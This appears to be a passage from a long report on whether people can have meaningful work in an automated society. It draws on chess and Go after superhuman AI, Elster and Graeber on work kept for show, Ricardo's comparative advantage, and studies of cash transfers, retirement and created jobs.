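In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, and today a free program on a phone can beat anyone alive. People still play chess. *Chess Stats*, a page on Chess.com, says the site reached one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014 and 225 million by September 2025. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) announced the next milestone early this year. These figures count registrations, including people who played only a few times. Daily play is better evidence that people still play, and *State of Chess* (2026) counts 23,035,551 games between human players on 17 February 2026. Lichess, a free rival, has more than 7 billion rated games in its public database.

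These figures show that a game can boom even when machines play it better than people. They don't show that the machines helped, because chess also benefited from the pandemic, online streaming, television and a young Indian world champion. By contrast, Japanese leisure surveys show far fewer Go players than in the 1980s, but most of that decline came before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

The quality of professional Go has improved since then. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning with what they would have been if she had played the program's choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman AI appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were more often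 good. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who studied about 750,000 professional moves, found that the improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players. Because both studies used a program to judge the moves, some of the gain may come from memorising what programs recommend in the opening. But memorisation alone wouldn't easily explain why unfamiliar moves also got better.

The machines have also made cheating easy. Suits argues that a cheat can't really win, because winning a game means reaching its goal within the rules. People still cheat, for example by consulting a phone in the toilet, and Chess.com now monitors players in some prize events with software called Proctor. A town that built its life around games would need people to agree on which help was allowed, and somebody to enforce it.

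Chess and Go are good evidence that people can enjoy and improve at something machines do better. They are weaker evidence that games could replace work, because most players have a job, a family or schoolwork to go back to, and only a few professionals make a living from either game.

### Stakes that players can switch off

Yudkowsky argues that a computer game is a kind of synthetic work, and that if people want it without the effort, programmers can keep making it easier until the player just stares at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He thinks a real challenge needs effort and a chance of losing that nobody has fixed in advance. Astral Codex Ten raises a related doubt about sport. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each would lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would test little more than who missed the fewest training sessions.

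People are quite good at sticking with a chosen challenge, though, even when an easier option is available. Marathon runners run the course even when a bus follows the same route. Many stakes also can't be turned off, such as the embarrassment of losing to a relative. Millions of people play chess online for nothing but a rating, which suggests that small stakes can hold people's attention, at least for an evening.

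People who want mortal danger are harder to satisfy. Bostrom briefly suggests zones with no machines to rescue people. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen when a climber in such a zone falls into a crevasse and screams that she has changed her mind. If the machines save her, the danger wasn't real, and if they don't, they let her die for the sake of a rule. Today's mountaineers don't face this problem, because their rescuers sometimes can't reach them. Deliberately putting climbers beyond rescue would be strange, and most people who like a challenge wouldn't ask for it.

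### Duties to other people

Much necessary work is like feeding a baby, in that somebody suffers if it stops, whereas giving up a hobby such as crosswords wrongs nobody. For many people, the fact that others depend on their work is the reason to get up on mornings when they would rather stay in bed.

Games do create some duties. A goalkeeper who doesn't turn up lets down ten team-mates, and a chess club can't meet if nobody unlocks the hall. The goalkeeper and the person with the key both make a contribution in the sense used here. But if the whole team got bored, it could disband and nobody would be much worse off. Bostrom's pledge, in which somebody makes herself miserable until a stranger climbs a mountain, is meant to create a duty that is harder to drop, but it is close to blackmail. A football crowd gives its players much the same reason to try without threatening them.

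Defenders of chosen challenges can answer that, without necessary work, people would still have children, friends and dying parents to care for. A machine might comfort a dying man more skilfully than his sister does, but he may want his sister. This is a good defence of life in the receiving town but a weaker defence of games, because these duties come from love and kinship, and nobody takes them up for the challenge.

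### Who supplies the players

Being excellent at chess gives a town's residents no control over their water supply. In Banks's Culture, anyone may call a vote on anything, and every human and machine affected can vote. But machines usually carry out the decisions, while people on a rota act more as liaison officers than as executives. On a starship, Banks says, even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour, and he places the humans aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Citizens may leave, but they lose the Culture's technology if they do. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* calls the Minds' control absolute and argues that even Special Circumstances, the branch that sends human agents on dangerous missions, is a sham, because the Minds could build better agents. Banks's Minds are mostly kind, but the humans who depend on them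 are in a similar position to the slave with a kind master in Pettit's example.

Yudkowsky's stable rules would reduce this dependence, because people could plan around a provider that never made exceptions. Pettit would still ask who could change the rules and whether the superintelligence could return.

People can play games and still oversee the waterworks. Those who run a chess league learn to chair meetings, manage money and settle disputes, which is useful practice for serving on a water board if the town still has one. The governing town could also turn its twice-yearly drill into a race between districts to get clean water flowing by hand. The race would challenge the crews and prepare them to run the plant if the control system failed.

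## How to tell a real contribution from work kept for show

Appearances are a poor guide to whether work is a real contribution. A visitor might think the governing town's crews were holding a sports day as they raced to get clean water flowing, and that the several hundred people reading safety reports in the signing town were carrying out a serious inspection. A town's good intentions are no better a guide. A May 2026 opinion piece in Deseret News insists that AI must never replace human judgment, responsibility or service, and the signing town's council could sincerely claim to be following that advice.

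### Elster's argument

Jon Elster argued in "Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?" (1988) that jobs created to supply self-respect are self-defeating, which is a reason to expect the signing town to fail even on its own terms. Desmond (2025) restates the argument in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*. People's self-esteem depends largely on whether others value what they do, and others value work that benefits them. If the government gives someone a job for the sake of her self-esteem, she and her neighbours may see it as a handout she didn't earn. The effect is likely to be worse if the job visibly costs more than it produces.

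The argument rests on a more general idea that some good things come only as side effects. Elster (1986) calls them "essentially by-products", because they disappear when people make them the main purpose. A chess player may get deep satisfaction from an elegant game, but only by trying to win, since there is no elegant way of losing. Elster's political example is the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote in nineteenth-century Britain. The historian E. P. Thompson once defended a rally on the grounds that it gave people self-respect, as Chartism had, even though it was unlikely to change anything. Elster replies that the Chartists gained self-respect because they thought they might win.

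This is awkward for Mill, who praised parish offices partly for their effects on the people who held them. Elster allows an outside observer to praise institutions for such effects, as Tocqueville did in America. But he thinks the designers of an institution can't coherently give those effects as their public reason for it. If the only purpose of a water board were to improve its members, they would have nothing serious to discuss, and so would not improve.

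*Work, Social Status and Self-Esteem* (Sogani, 2025) uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of self-respect. *Recognition* self-respect is a secure belief in one's own dignity and rights. *Appraisal* self-respect is confidence that one's aims and talents are worth something, and most people need some praise from others to keep it up. Elster's argument concerns appraisal self-respect. A resident who has never done anything useful can still have recognition self-respect and insist that officials treat her as an equal.

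### Whether the worker has to know

Suppose the signing town kept its secret perfectly. A retired nurse reads every report, spots a wrong figure and goes home pleased. She has the self-respect the council wanted her to have, but it rests on a false belief about her work, as it might in the experience machine. The secret would also be hard to keep, because paying several hundred people takes a budget and somebody will ask what the money is for.

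By Elster's argument, her self-respect will suffer if she finds out. Desmond reports two reasons the philosopher Gregory Kavka gave for doubting this. A job that someone gets as a right may do less for her self-esteem than one she won in competition, but still more than having no job. People also probably judge a colleague more by what she does at work than by how she got there. Desmond admits that his own version of the argument is partly conjecture. Few job guarantees exist to study, so he cites research on preferential hiring, in which others tended to presume that the people selected were incompetent. But that research is about how someone got a position and hardly bears on whether the position serves a purpose. The experiments with created jobs in the next section are more direct evidence.

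Kavka's second reason also distinguishes why a job exists from what it achieves. In 1933 the US government set up the Civilian Conservation Corps largely to give unemployed young men work, and they planted about three billion trees, which held the soil in place whatever the government's motive. Elster's argument is therefore convincing against jobs that produce nothing except the worker's self-respect, but much weaker against useful jobs that a government creates partly for the worker's sake.

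Arneson (1990) defends guaranteed jobs against the claim that people who can't earn a living in the market can't respect themselves. He also argues, without relying on self-respect, that offering the poor jobs instead of cash screens out "nonneedy bohemians". But signing sessions held only for show would deter them about as well as planting trees would, so this argument can justify work that contributes nothing. Screening also matters less when provision is so cheap that nobody minds supporting people who don't need it.

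### Whether a market has to set the value

One simple test of useful work is whether somebody will pay what it costs. Pateman (1998), in *Contributing to Democracy*, complains that people who want citizens to contribute rarely ask what a contribution is, and usually assume that only employment counts. By that standard, a father who looks after his twins contributes nothing, but if he and a neighbour paid each other to look after their children, both would be contributing. Prices can also make work look more useful than it is. Two rival firms may each spend a fortune on advertising that does little except cancel out the other's.

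Desmond defines a *social contribution* as labour that serves other people's interests, whether or not anyone pays for it. He argues that the benefits of work other than income, such as esteem, the use of one's abilities and being needed, come from contributing and not from being paid. This seems right, but payment is useful evidence that somebody wanted the result enough to give something up for it. When work is unpaid, a town needs another way to find out whether anyone wants the result that much.

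A job can also be useful without paying for itself. Howard (2005), in *Basic Income and Job Guarantees*, considers a society where the government has created every job that covers its own cost or supplies a public good, but some people still can't find work. Any further jobs would need a permanent subsidy, paid for with money that could go to healthcare or a higher basic income. Howard imagines Jane, who wants a job, and Jim, who prefers a simple life with plenty of leisure. Howard thinks subsidizing Jane's job would be unfair to Jim because it would lower his income.

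That argument is about fair shares and doesn't show that Jane's work is a sham. Suppose she mends pavements for $30,000 a year and the repairs are worth $20,000 to the residents. If she would otherwise be idle, her wage only moves money from taxpayers to her, and the town gets better pavements. The town as a whole is worse off only if her tools, materials and supervision cost more than $20,000. Jim may still object to paying, but wheelchair users would miss her work if she stopped.

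Howard doesn't think income is always enough. He mentions Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a few people run the machines and offices while many others have an income but aren't needed. He would accept some spending on positions that give people a voice and let them use their abilities, and he sees no reason why these should all be paid jobs.

### Asking the workers

The anthropologist David Graeber thought workers were the best judges of whether their own jobs had a point. In a 2013 essay and the book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he described jobs so unnecessary or harmful that even the people doing them can't justify them, though they feel obliged to pretend they can. He distinguished these from jobs such as cleaning, which are often badly paid but do some good. He blamed "managerial feudalism", arguing that as firms came to make more of their money from finance than from production,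 bosses surrounded themselves with retainers, as feudal lords had done, and the retainers wanted their own retainers. In his account, automation freed people to fill these posts, and student debt pushed graduates into them. If Graeber was right, rich economies have been creating work for show on a huge scale for decades.

Most of Graeber's evidence came from workers who got in touch to praise his essay and describe their own jobs, so they were likely to agree with him already. His statistics came mainly from two polls, in which 37% of British workers said their job didn't make a meaningful contribution to the world and 40% of Dutch workers said their job wasn't meaningful. He also counted useful work done in support of pointless jobs, such as cleaning a lobbyist's office, and concluded that more than half of all work could stop without making any real difference.

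*Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) tested Graeber's claims against large surveys of European employees. In 2015, 4.8% of nearly 30,000 employees said they rarely or never had the feeling of doing useful work. The share had fallen from over 7% in 2005, while Graeber thought it was rising fast. A separate study of 37 countries, cited in the paper, found that 8% of workers disagreed that their job was useful to society.

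The pattern across occupations was close to the reverse of what Graeber expected.

| Occupation (EU, 2015) | Rarely or never feel they do useful work |
|---|---|
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Refuse and other elementary workers | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |

Among British workers under 30, those without a degree were twice as likely as graduates to feel useless, which is evidence against the theory's claim about student debt.

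Some of the gap between 37% and 4.8% comes from the questions. Asking whether a job makes "a meaningful contribution to the world" sets a high standard for work in a shoe shop. The European survey sets a low one, since Soffia and colleagues count people who feel useful only "sometimes" as having useful jobs. Some people may also not like to tell an interviewer that their job is pointless. But the wording can't easily explain why labourers feel useless more often than administrators. The data also predate generative AI. Horwath (2026), in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, describes office workers who have begun to suspect their work is pointless, including a man on a commuter train who finished a call about profit margins and took out a pink hat he was knitting for his niece. Horwath relies on conversations with people he meets, so his account can't show how common the feeling is.

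Graeber was probably right that people who feel useless at work tend to have lower well-being. British workers who felt useless averaged 49.3 on a 100-point scale of well-being, compared with 64.5 for the rest. Soffia and colleagues point out that depressed people may also underrate their work, and suggest that many people feel useless because of poor management, or because they get no recognition for their skills or no chance to use them.

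If so, neither survey measures how much work is really for show. A city would notice within days if its refuse workers stopped working, yet almost one in ten of them feels useless. The conscientious signers feel useful but are not. To find out whether work is real, we have to look at what happens to its result.

### Five questions

The definitions of participation, discretion and contribution suggest what to look for.

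Work counts as participation if the person's choice can change the result, even when the choice is small. A night worker who follows a checklist is participating if skipping a valve would leave a street without water.

One test is whether a person can refuse to approve something, or refuse to do the work at all. Someone who can do neither is being used by others, even if her work is very useful, as the work of enslaved cotton pickers was.

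*Does anyone rely on the work?* Almost every job suits somebody, so it helps to ask whether anyone would be worse off if the person did the work badly. The signing town's council wouldn't be, because it relies on signatures only to make the water look supervised, and a careless signature looks the same as a careful one. Ceremonial work can pass this test. If a palace guard marches badly, the crowd is disappointed, and nobody has misled them about his purpose.

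*Do people learn the results of their work?* People who never find out can't correct their mistakes, and they have only someone else's word that the work matters. Finding out long afterward can cause the same problems.

A person can make a real contribution only if she has enough skill, time and information for her choice to be better than a guess. Commonplace describes the philosopher Jeffrey Hanson's reading of Plato, in which a job is mastery of some part of the world that meets a genuine need. A carpenter, for example, knows what wood can bear.

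Work is for show if nobody relies on its result, however skilled the worker is, so the answers can't simply be added up into a score. The other answers show whether useful work also gives the person any control and whether it is likely to stay useful.

The receiving town has no work to assess. Its residents may lack something, but nobody is deceiving them about it. The signers' choices change nothing, and nobody relies on them. A signer who refuses loses her fee, and the report takes effect anyway. Signers never hear what happened to their comments. A signer may well be competent, if she used to be a chemist, and that makes the waste worse. The council could fix this at fairly little expense. If any twenty signers could hold up a report until an engineer answered their objection in public, people would have a reason to read carefully and the town would have a reason to want careful readers.

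The governing town's board passes easily at first. It can send back a plan, families in the old quarter depend on its priorities, and lead tests show whether it chose well. Its weak point is that members may gradually lose the competence to understand the plans. The emergency crew is harder to judge, because in most years nobody needs it. One check is to ask what the town would have to do if the crew disbanded. The town relies on the crew if it would have to build storage tanks or sign a contract with a neighbouring town. If nobody would change any plans, the drill has become a hobby or a ceremony.

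### Five harder cases

| | Can their choice change the result? | Can they refuse? | Does anyone rely on the work? | Do they learn how it turned out? | Could they do it competently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | Yes, one vote can sometimes block a verdict | Not usually to serve, but yes to convict | Yes | They hear the verdict, but rarely learn if it was right | Usually, though complex fraud is hard |
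| Volunteer firefighter | Yes | Yes, by leaving the brigade | Yes | Yes, usually the same day | Yes, with training |
| Pilot flying by hand when the autopilot could do it | Yes | Usually, by switching the autopilot on | Yes, and later if the autopilot fails | Yes, within seconds | Yes, if she keeps practising |
| Holder of a sinecure in an oil state | No | He can resign, but no work stops | No | There is nothing to learn | Perhaps, but nobody finds out |
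| Official who signs machine decisions | Only if her refusal stops them | On paper, yes | Only if she catches errors | Often only after an appeal | Only with enough time and information |

A juror does compulsory work for little money and may never find out whether she was right, yet her work matters a great deal. So work can be a real contribution even if the person didn't choose it and gets little feedback. A legal system can partly make up for the lack of feedback by having twelve people argue over the evidence and letting a higher court review the case.

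On a calm day, the pilot's passengers would land safely if she left the autopilot on, so her flying adds little to that flight. It is valuable mostly because it keeps up her skill for when the autopilot fails. A later section examines this benefit.

A *sinecure* is a paid post with little or no work attached. An oil state's ruler may depend on such posts to keep educated young men from protesting, but nobody depends on the work the men do in them. A holder could suddenly lose his income and title without anyone noticing a difference in the service.

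We can learn almost nothing about the official's contribution from her job title. If she has to approve forty decisions an hour, she has 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to check a date of birth but not to judge whether a family should lose its home. Her employer may still value her signature because it gives them someone to blame. One way to test her contribution is to slip a few wrong decisions in among the real ones and see whether she stops them. This report later covers how often people in her position stop such decisions, along with other evidence about responsibility in institutions.

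### Slow people and fast machines

None of the five questions is about whether a machine could do the work faster, because a person's help can be a real contribution even if a machine is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo's theory of *comparative advantage* (1817) explains why. In this theory, a producer's advantage depends on how much of one thing it gives up to make another.

Suppose a machine can make 100 units of A or 50 units of B in an hour, and a person can make 1 unit of A or 2 units of B. The machine is 100 times faster at A and 25 times faster at B. But each unit of B made by the machine means 2 fewer units of A, while each unit of B made by the person means only half a unit less. If the town needs 2 units of B every hour, the person can make them and free the machine to make A.

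| Who makes the 2 units of B | Units of A the town also gets |
|---|---|
| The machine, while the person rests | 96 |
| The machine, while the person makes A | 97 |
| The person | 100 |
| The person, if handling her takes 3 minutes of machine time | 95 |

The machine would need 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes, to make the 2 units of B, and it can make 4 units of A in that time. The person's hour is therefore worth 4 units of A to the town, even though she works much more slowly than the machine.

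The last row shows the limit. The machine may have to give her instructions, check her work and correct her mistakes. If this takes more than 2.4 minutes of machine time for every hour she works, her contribution is negative even if she works hard, and the town would have more if she stayed at home.

Faster machines tighten this limit. Suppose the machine becomes twice as fast at both tasks. The person's hour is still worth 4 units of A, but the machine now needs only 1.2 minutes to replace it. If handling her takes 2 minutes, she added slightly to the town's output before the improvement but now reduces it by more than two units. People could therefore drop out of production even though they keep their comparative advantage.

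The example assumes that machine time is scarce and that the town wants more A. If the machine stands idle every night, or everyone already has as much A as they can use, freeing 2.4 minutes is worth nothing. It is worth almost nothing if anyone can build another machine for very little money. The example also leaves out work whose value depends on who does it, such as voting or sitting with a dying brother. Nor does it show that the person has any power over the owner, who can lose at most 4 units out of 100 and so has little reason to give in when the person threatens to stop.

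It also leaves open whether she could live on her wage. In the example, nobody gains by paying her more than 4 units of A an hour, and the cost of managing her work lowers that limit. If a day's food and rent cost 50 units, she would earn at most 32 in eight hours. Her contribution would be real, but she would still need the town's support, and she might reasonably ask why she should spend eight hours a day on the work.

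## What studies show about income without work and about created jobs

Suppose the town gives the slow worker the 50 units she lives on whether or not she works. Defenders of comfort would expect her to be no worse off if she stayed home. If Elster is right, a job invented to make her feel useful won't do so. Researchers have gathered evidence on both claims by following people who receive money without working for it and by giving jobs to people who had none.

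### The village that lost its factory

Much of this research goes back to Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in stages in 1929 and 1930. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied it in 1931 and 1932, when about three-quarters of its families had nobody in regular work. They collected family budgets and diaries, counted library loans and timed people walking down the main street.

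The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Library loans fell by nearly half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging, and clubs lost members. Men dawdled along the street and could hardly say how they had spent the day. Women had also lost their wages, but they still had households to run. Most villagers did not take up the active pleasures that Bertrand Russell thought rested people would turn to.

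Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, a recognised place in society and regular activity. People can find each of these elsewhere, for instance in a choir or a chess club, but in her view a job provides them together, and the need for money makes people turn up even when they don't feel like it.

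Marienthal is limited evidence of what losing work does by itself, because its people were also desperately poor. When Jahoda's team sorted families by how well they were coping, the families coping best had nearly twice as much money per person as the most apathetic. The villagers might have kept borrowing books if they had still received their wages after the factory closed.

A 1938 review of more than 100 studies from the Depression found that unemployment led to apathy more than to political radicalism (summarised in Kasy and Lehner, 2025, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*). Mill would have expected apathy in people with nothing to do, but the unemployed in these studies were also poor, and poverty may have caused it.

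### Money by chance

Lotteries come close to separating the two, because chance decides who gets the money. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had similar chances of winning but won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle past between 1% and 2% of other people. The gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. Effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

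Most lottery winners kept working. In an earlier study of Swedish players, Cesarini and colleagues found that a prize reduced yearly earnings by about 1% of its value, so someone who won $200,000 earned roughly $2,000 less a year. American winners seem to respond more strongly. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced earnings by about 50 cents.

A monthly payment is closer to what an automated society might provide than a lottery prize that can be spent all at once. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, organised one of the largest trials of such payments. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment lowered the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and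 the working week by 1.3 hours. In a later revision of the paper, they estimated the fall in participation at nearly 4 points. Recipients' partners also worked a little less.

Recipients spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. They did not move into better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues found no clear increase in training or education overall. In a companion paper on health, the team found that recipients were at first less stressed and better able to afford food, but these gains faded. By the second year, the researchers could rule out even small improvements in mental health. In another companion paper, David Broockman and colleagues found little effect on political participation.

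A German trial had more encouraging results. In 2025 the research institute DIW Berlin and the charity Mein Grundeinkommen reported on 122 people who had received €1,200 a month for three years. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone on low to middle incomes. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as did the comparison group, but were more satisfied with their lives. With only 122 recipients, the trial could have missed a modest reduction in work. The Americans were also poorer at the start, which might explain part of the difference in well-being. Everyone in both trials knew that the payments would stop, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

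### The Cherokee dividend

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, has paid its members a share of its casino profits since the late 1990s, whether or not they work. Researchers had already been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them American Indian. They could therefore compare Cherokee families before and after the payments began, and also compare them with neighbours who received nothing.

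Randall Akee and colleagues reported in 2010 that Cherokee parents did not work less. Among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year was associated with about one more year of schooling by age 21 and a 22% lower chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17. The schooling result needs some caution, because young members who finished high school could collect the money saved for them at 18 instead of waiting until 21. But another team found that accidental deaths rose in months when large payments arrived.

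Akee and colleagues later studied voting, a more direct measure of participation. Children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults if their household had received the dividend. Their parents' voting did not change. Guaranteed income may therefore help people become active citizens if their families receive it while they are growing up, perhaps because they stay in school longer.

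The payments also come from a business that the tribe owns, and members elect the council that governs the tribe. In that respect, members are more like the residents of the governing town than those of the receiving town. Their experience is encouraging about income without work, but it offers little evidence about people who receive such an income and have no say in how it is provided.

### Retirement

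Retirement is the most common form of income without work, and in rich countries it often lasts twenty years. In "Mental Retirement" (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis asked whether retirement dulls the mind. They used a memory test from surveys in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. The interviewer reads out ten words, and the person recalls as many as possible immediately and again a few minutes later, so the top score is 20.

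Rohwedder and Willis estimated that retirement lowered the scores of people in their early sixties by nearly 5 points on a 20-point memory test. They used differences in national pension rules, which push people into retirement at different ages whatever the state of their memory. Comparing retired people directly with workers would be misleading, since people whose memory is failing may retire early.

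The estimate of how much retirement harms memory is probably much too high. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello pointed out in 2013 that pension ages are correlated with schooling, and people with more schooling do better on memory tests in old age. Accounting for schooling removed a large part of the effect. Norma Coe and colleagues studied American men whose employers had offered them early retirement, and found no harm to white-collar workers and a possible benefit to manual workers.

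Some later studies still find a cognitive loss. Baowen Xue and colleagues found in 2018 that British civil servants' verbal memory declined 38% faster after retirement than before, though their other mental abilities showed no such change. Plamen Nikolov and colleagues found that a new pension in rural China lowered older people's scores on cognitive tests, particularly of delayed recall. The effect most likely depends on what people retire from and what they do next. For example, a packer who leaves a conveyor belt to help run an allotment society may use her mind more than she did at work.

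A study of German survey data by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although hardly anything else about their days changed. They were simply no longer expected to have a job. Some of the misery of unemployment may therefore come from this social expectation, which might disappear if machines did all the work.

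### Counting the neighbours

None of these studies compares people who are given money with people who are given a job paying the same amount. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, a mostly Muslim people whom the Myanmar army had driven out in 2017. It tested whether work benefits people beyond the pay. That idea goes back to Marienthal, where one woman said she missed the factory for more than its wages because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

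Refugees in the camps live largely on rations and may not legally take ordinary jobs. The team recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 who hadn't worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. For eight weeks, a control group got 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering a short survey. A cash group got 450 taka for the same survey, enough to at least double what they could normally consume. The third group earned an average of 450 taka a week by working.

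The job was to record what other people were doing. Four times a day, about three days a week, each worker walked round their part of the camp and observed fifteen neighbours of the same sex. For each neighbour, the worker put a tally mark under a small picture of an activity, such as napping, praying, queuing for rations or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours a day. Supervisors checked the sheets and could withhold pay for bad work, though they rarely did. Every week at least 98% of workers handed in all their sheets, and the share making mistakes soon fell to around 5%.

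The job improved well-being far more than the cash did. An index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control, rose by 0.21 among workers and by 0.06 among cash recipients, a rise too small to distinguish from zero. Depression scores improved by 0.24 standard deviations among workers, enough to move a person in the middle past about 9% of others, and by 0.01 among cash recipients. Life satisfaction, however, rose by similar amounts in both groups. Six weeks after the work ended, former workers still reported better well-being than the control group.

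Most of them also valued the work enough to give up money for it. In the abstract of the published article, Hussam and colleagues report that 66% of workers would forgo cash to continue for free. In the working paper's detailed results, 70% were willing to work another week for nothing at the end of the eight weeks, and 55% preferred this to receiving 200 taka, about the average refugee's savings, for a brief survey. The offers were real, and nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it.

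### Did the workers think the job was useful?

The team told workers that, to plan services, charities in the camps needed better information about how refugees spend their time. The study's main measures don't cover whether workers believed this or thought the tallies useful. The closest evidence comes from two questions, in which people ranked themselves against the person who brings the most value to their family and then against the person who brings the most value to their community.

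Workers ranked their own value to their families clearly higher than cash recipients ranked theirs. The gap in perceived value to the community was smaller and mostly disappeared once the team controlled for family rank. The Joint Data Center's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a short review of the study, reports little evidence that the job's community purpose produced the benefit, though the data don't rule it out. The workers seem to have felt better mainly because they had earned something for their families, and less because their work helped a charity plan latrines.

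The difference between men and women supports this. The figures below show the change relative to the control group, and higher numbers are better.

| Measure | Men, job | Men, cash | Women, job | Women, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Depression score | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Own value to the family | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Women's power in the household | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

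The job was clearly better than the cash for men, but the difference was small for women, and either one strengthened women's belief that they should have a say in household decisions. Men in the camp are expected to be breadwinners, so cash without work may remind them that they aren't. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, another summary, concludes that the job appears to help men more than women. This is plausible but not established, because only about 50 women were in the cash group and the differences between the sexes are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study also included only women whose husbands had allowed them to take part.

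Hussam and colleagues observe that the task was so simple that the refugees could have set up something like it themselves, but they hadn't, despite having hours of idle time every day. The difference was apparently that somebody else wanted the task done. This weakens the hope that challenges people choose for themselves will replace jobs. But few people would choose to count their neighbours' naps as a hobby, so a football league or a carpentry class would have been a fairer test.

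### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020, the public employment service of Lower Austria began a program in Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, that guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants received an offer after about eight weeks of training. Nobody who received one turned it down, although they could have done so without losing their benefits.

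Of the 112 people who became eligible before the programme ended in 2024, 80 found work. Thirteen got ordinary jobs, 22 got jobs with a wage subsidy, and 45 joined a new social enterprise. Its workers did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare. They could also propose projects, and their suggestions included a workshop for restoring furniture, help for elderly residents and a bicycle trail.

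Kasy and Lehner, an economist and a social policy researcher, helped to design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early group had started work. Some of the questions came from a scale based on Jahoda's list. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

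| Measure | Early group | Late group | Chance of so large a gain if the job had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Feeling valued by friends | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Having enough to do | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Meeting people | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Feeling useful to society | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Organised days | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% |

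General well-being also improved, from 0.58 to 0.73, but symptoms of anxiety and depression did not clearly change. These are averages for everyone offered an early start, including people who weren't yet working, so the effect on those who did work may be about twice as large.

Most of the gains are in the direction Jahoda would have predicted. Only 43 people answered these questions, so several of the weaker results could be real effects that the survey was too small to confirm. The bigger problem is that average monthly income rose from €888 to €1,280 with the programme, and the clearest gain was in people's finances. Unlike the Rohingya experiment, this study can't separate the effect of having a job from the effect of having another €392 a month.

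Comparisons with unemployed people in similar towns suggest that the benefits largely lasted into the following year, although only about a third of the people the team approached in those towns replied. Before starting work, people in the late group already reported higher well-being and status than the unemployed elsewhere, so being sure of a job seems to have helped a little.

The programme nearly eliminated long-term unemployment among those eligible, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that it took jobs from other residents. It temporarily raised the employment service's spending by 28%, and participants' incomes rose by the full amount of the extra spending.

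### Models taken apart

The refugees and the Austrians could both believe that somebody wanted their work. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested what happens when people can see that nobody wants it. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build Lego figures of 40 pieces each. Each student earned $2.00 for his first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever he liked.

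Half of the students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2, although the pay, the figures and the instructions were identical. The typical student in the first group continued until the pay for the next figure had fallen to $1.01, while the typical student in the second group stopped at $1.40.

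In a related experiment, students at MIT searched pages of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*, again for falling pay. When they wrote their names on the pages and the experimenter looked over each one before filing it, they completed 9.0 pages. When the experimenter put the pages into a pile without looking, they completed 6.8. When the experimenter fed the pages into a shredder, they completed 6.3, which was not clearly different from the number completed when the pages went into a pile.

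The signing town puts its readers' comments into a file that nobody opens. If its residents are like these students, then once they know this they will care about the reports hardly more than if the council shredded them. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that people can easily detect work kept for show. Finding pairs of letters was equally pointless for all the students, but they did a third more of it when the page had their name at the top and the experimenter glanced at it, so a council could keep up the pretence just by nodding at each signature.

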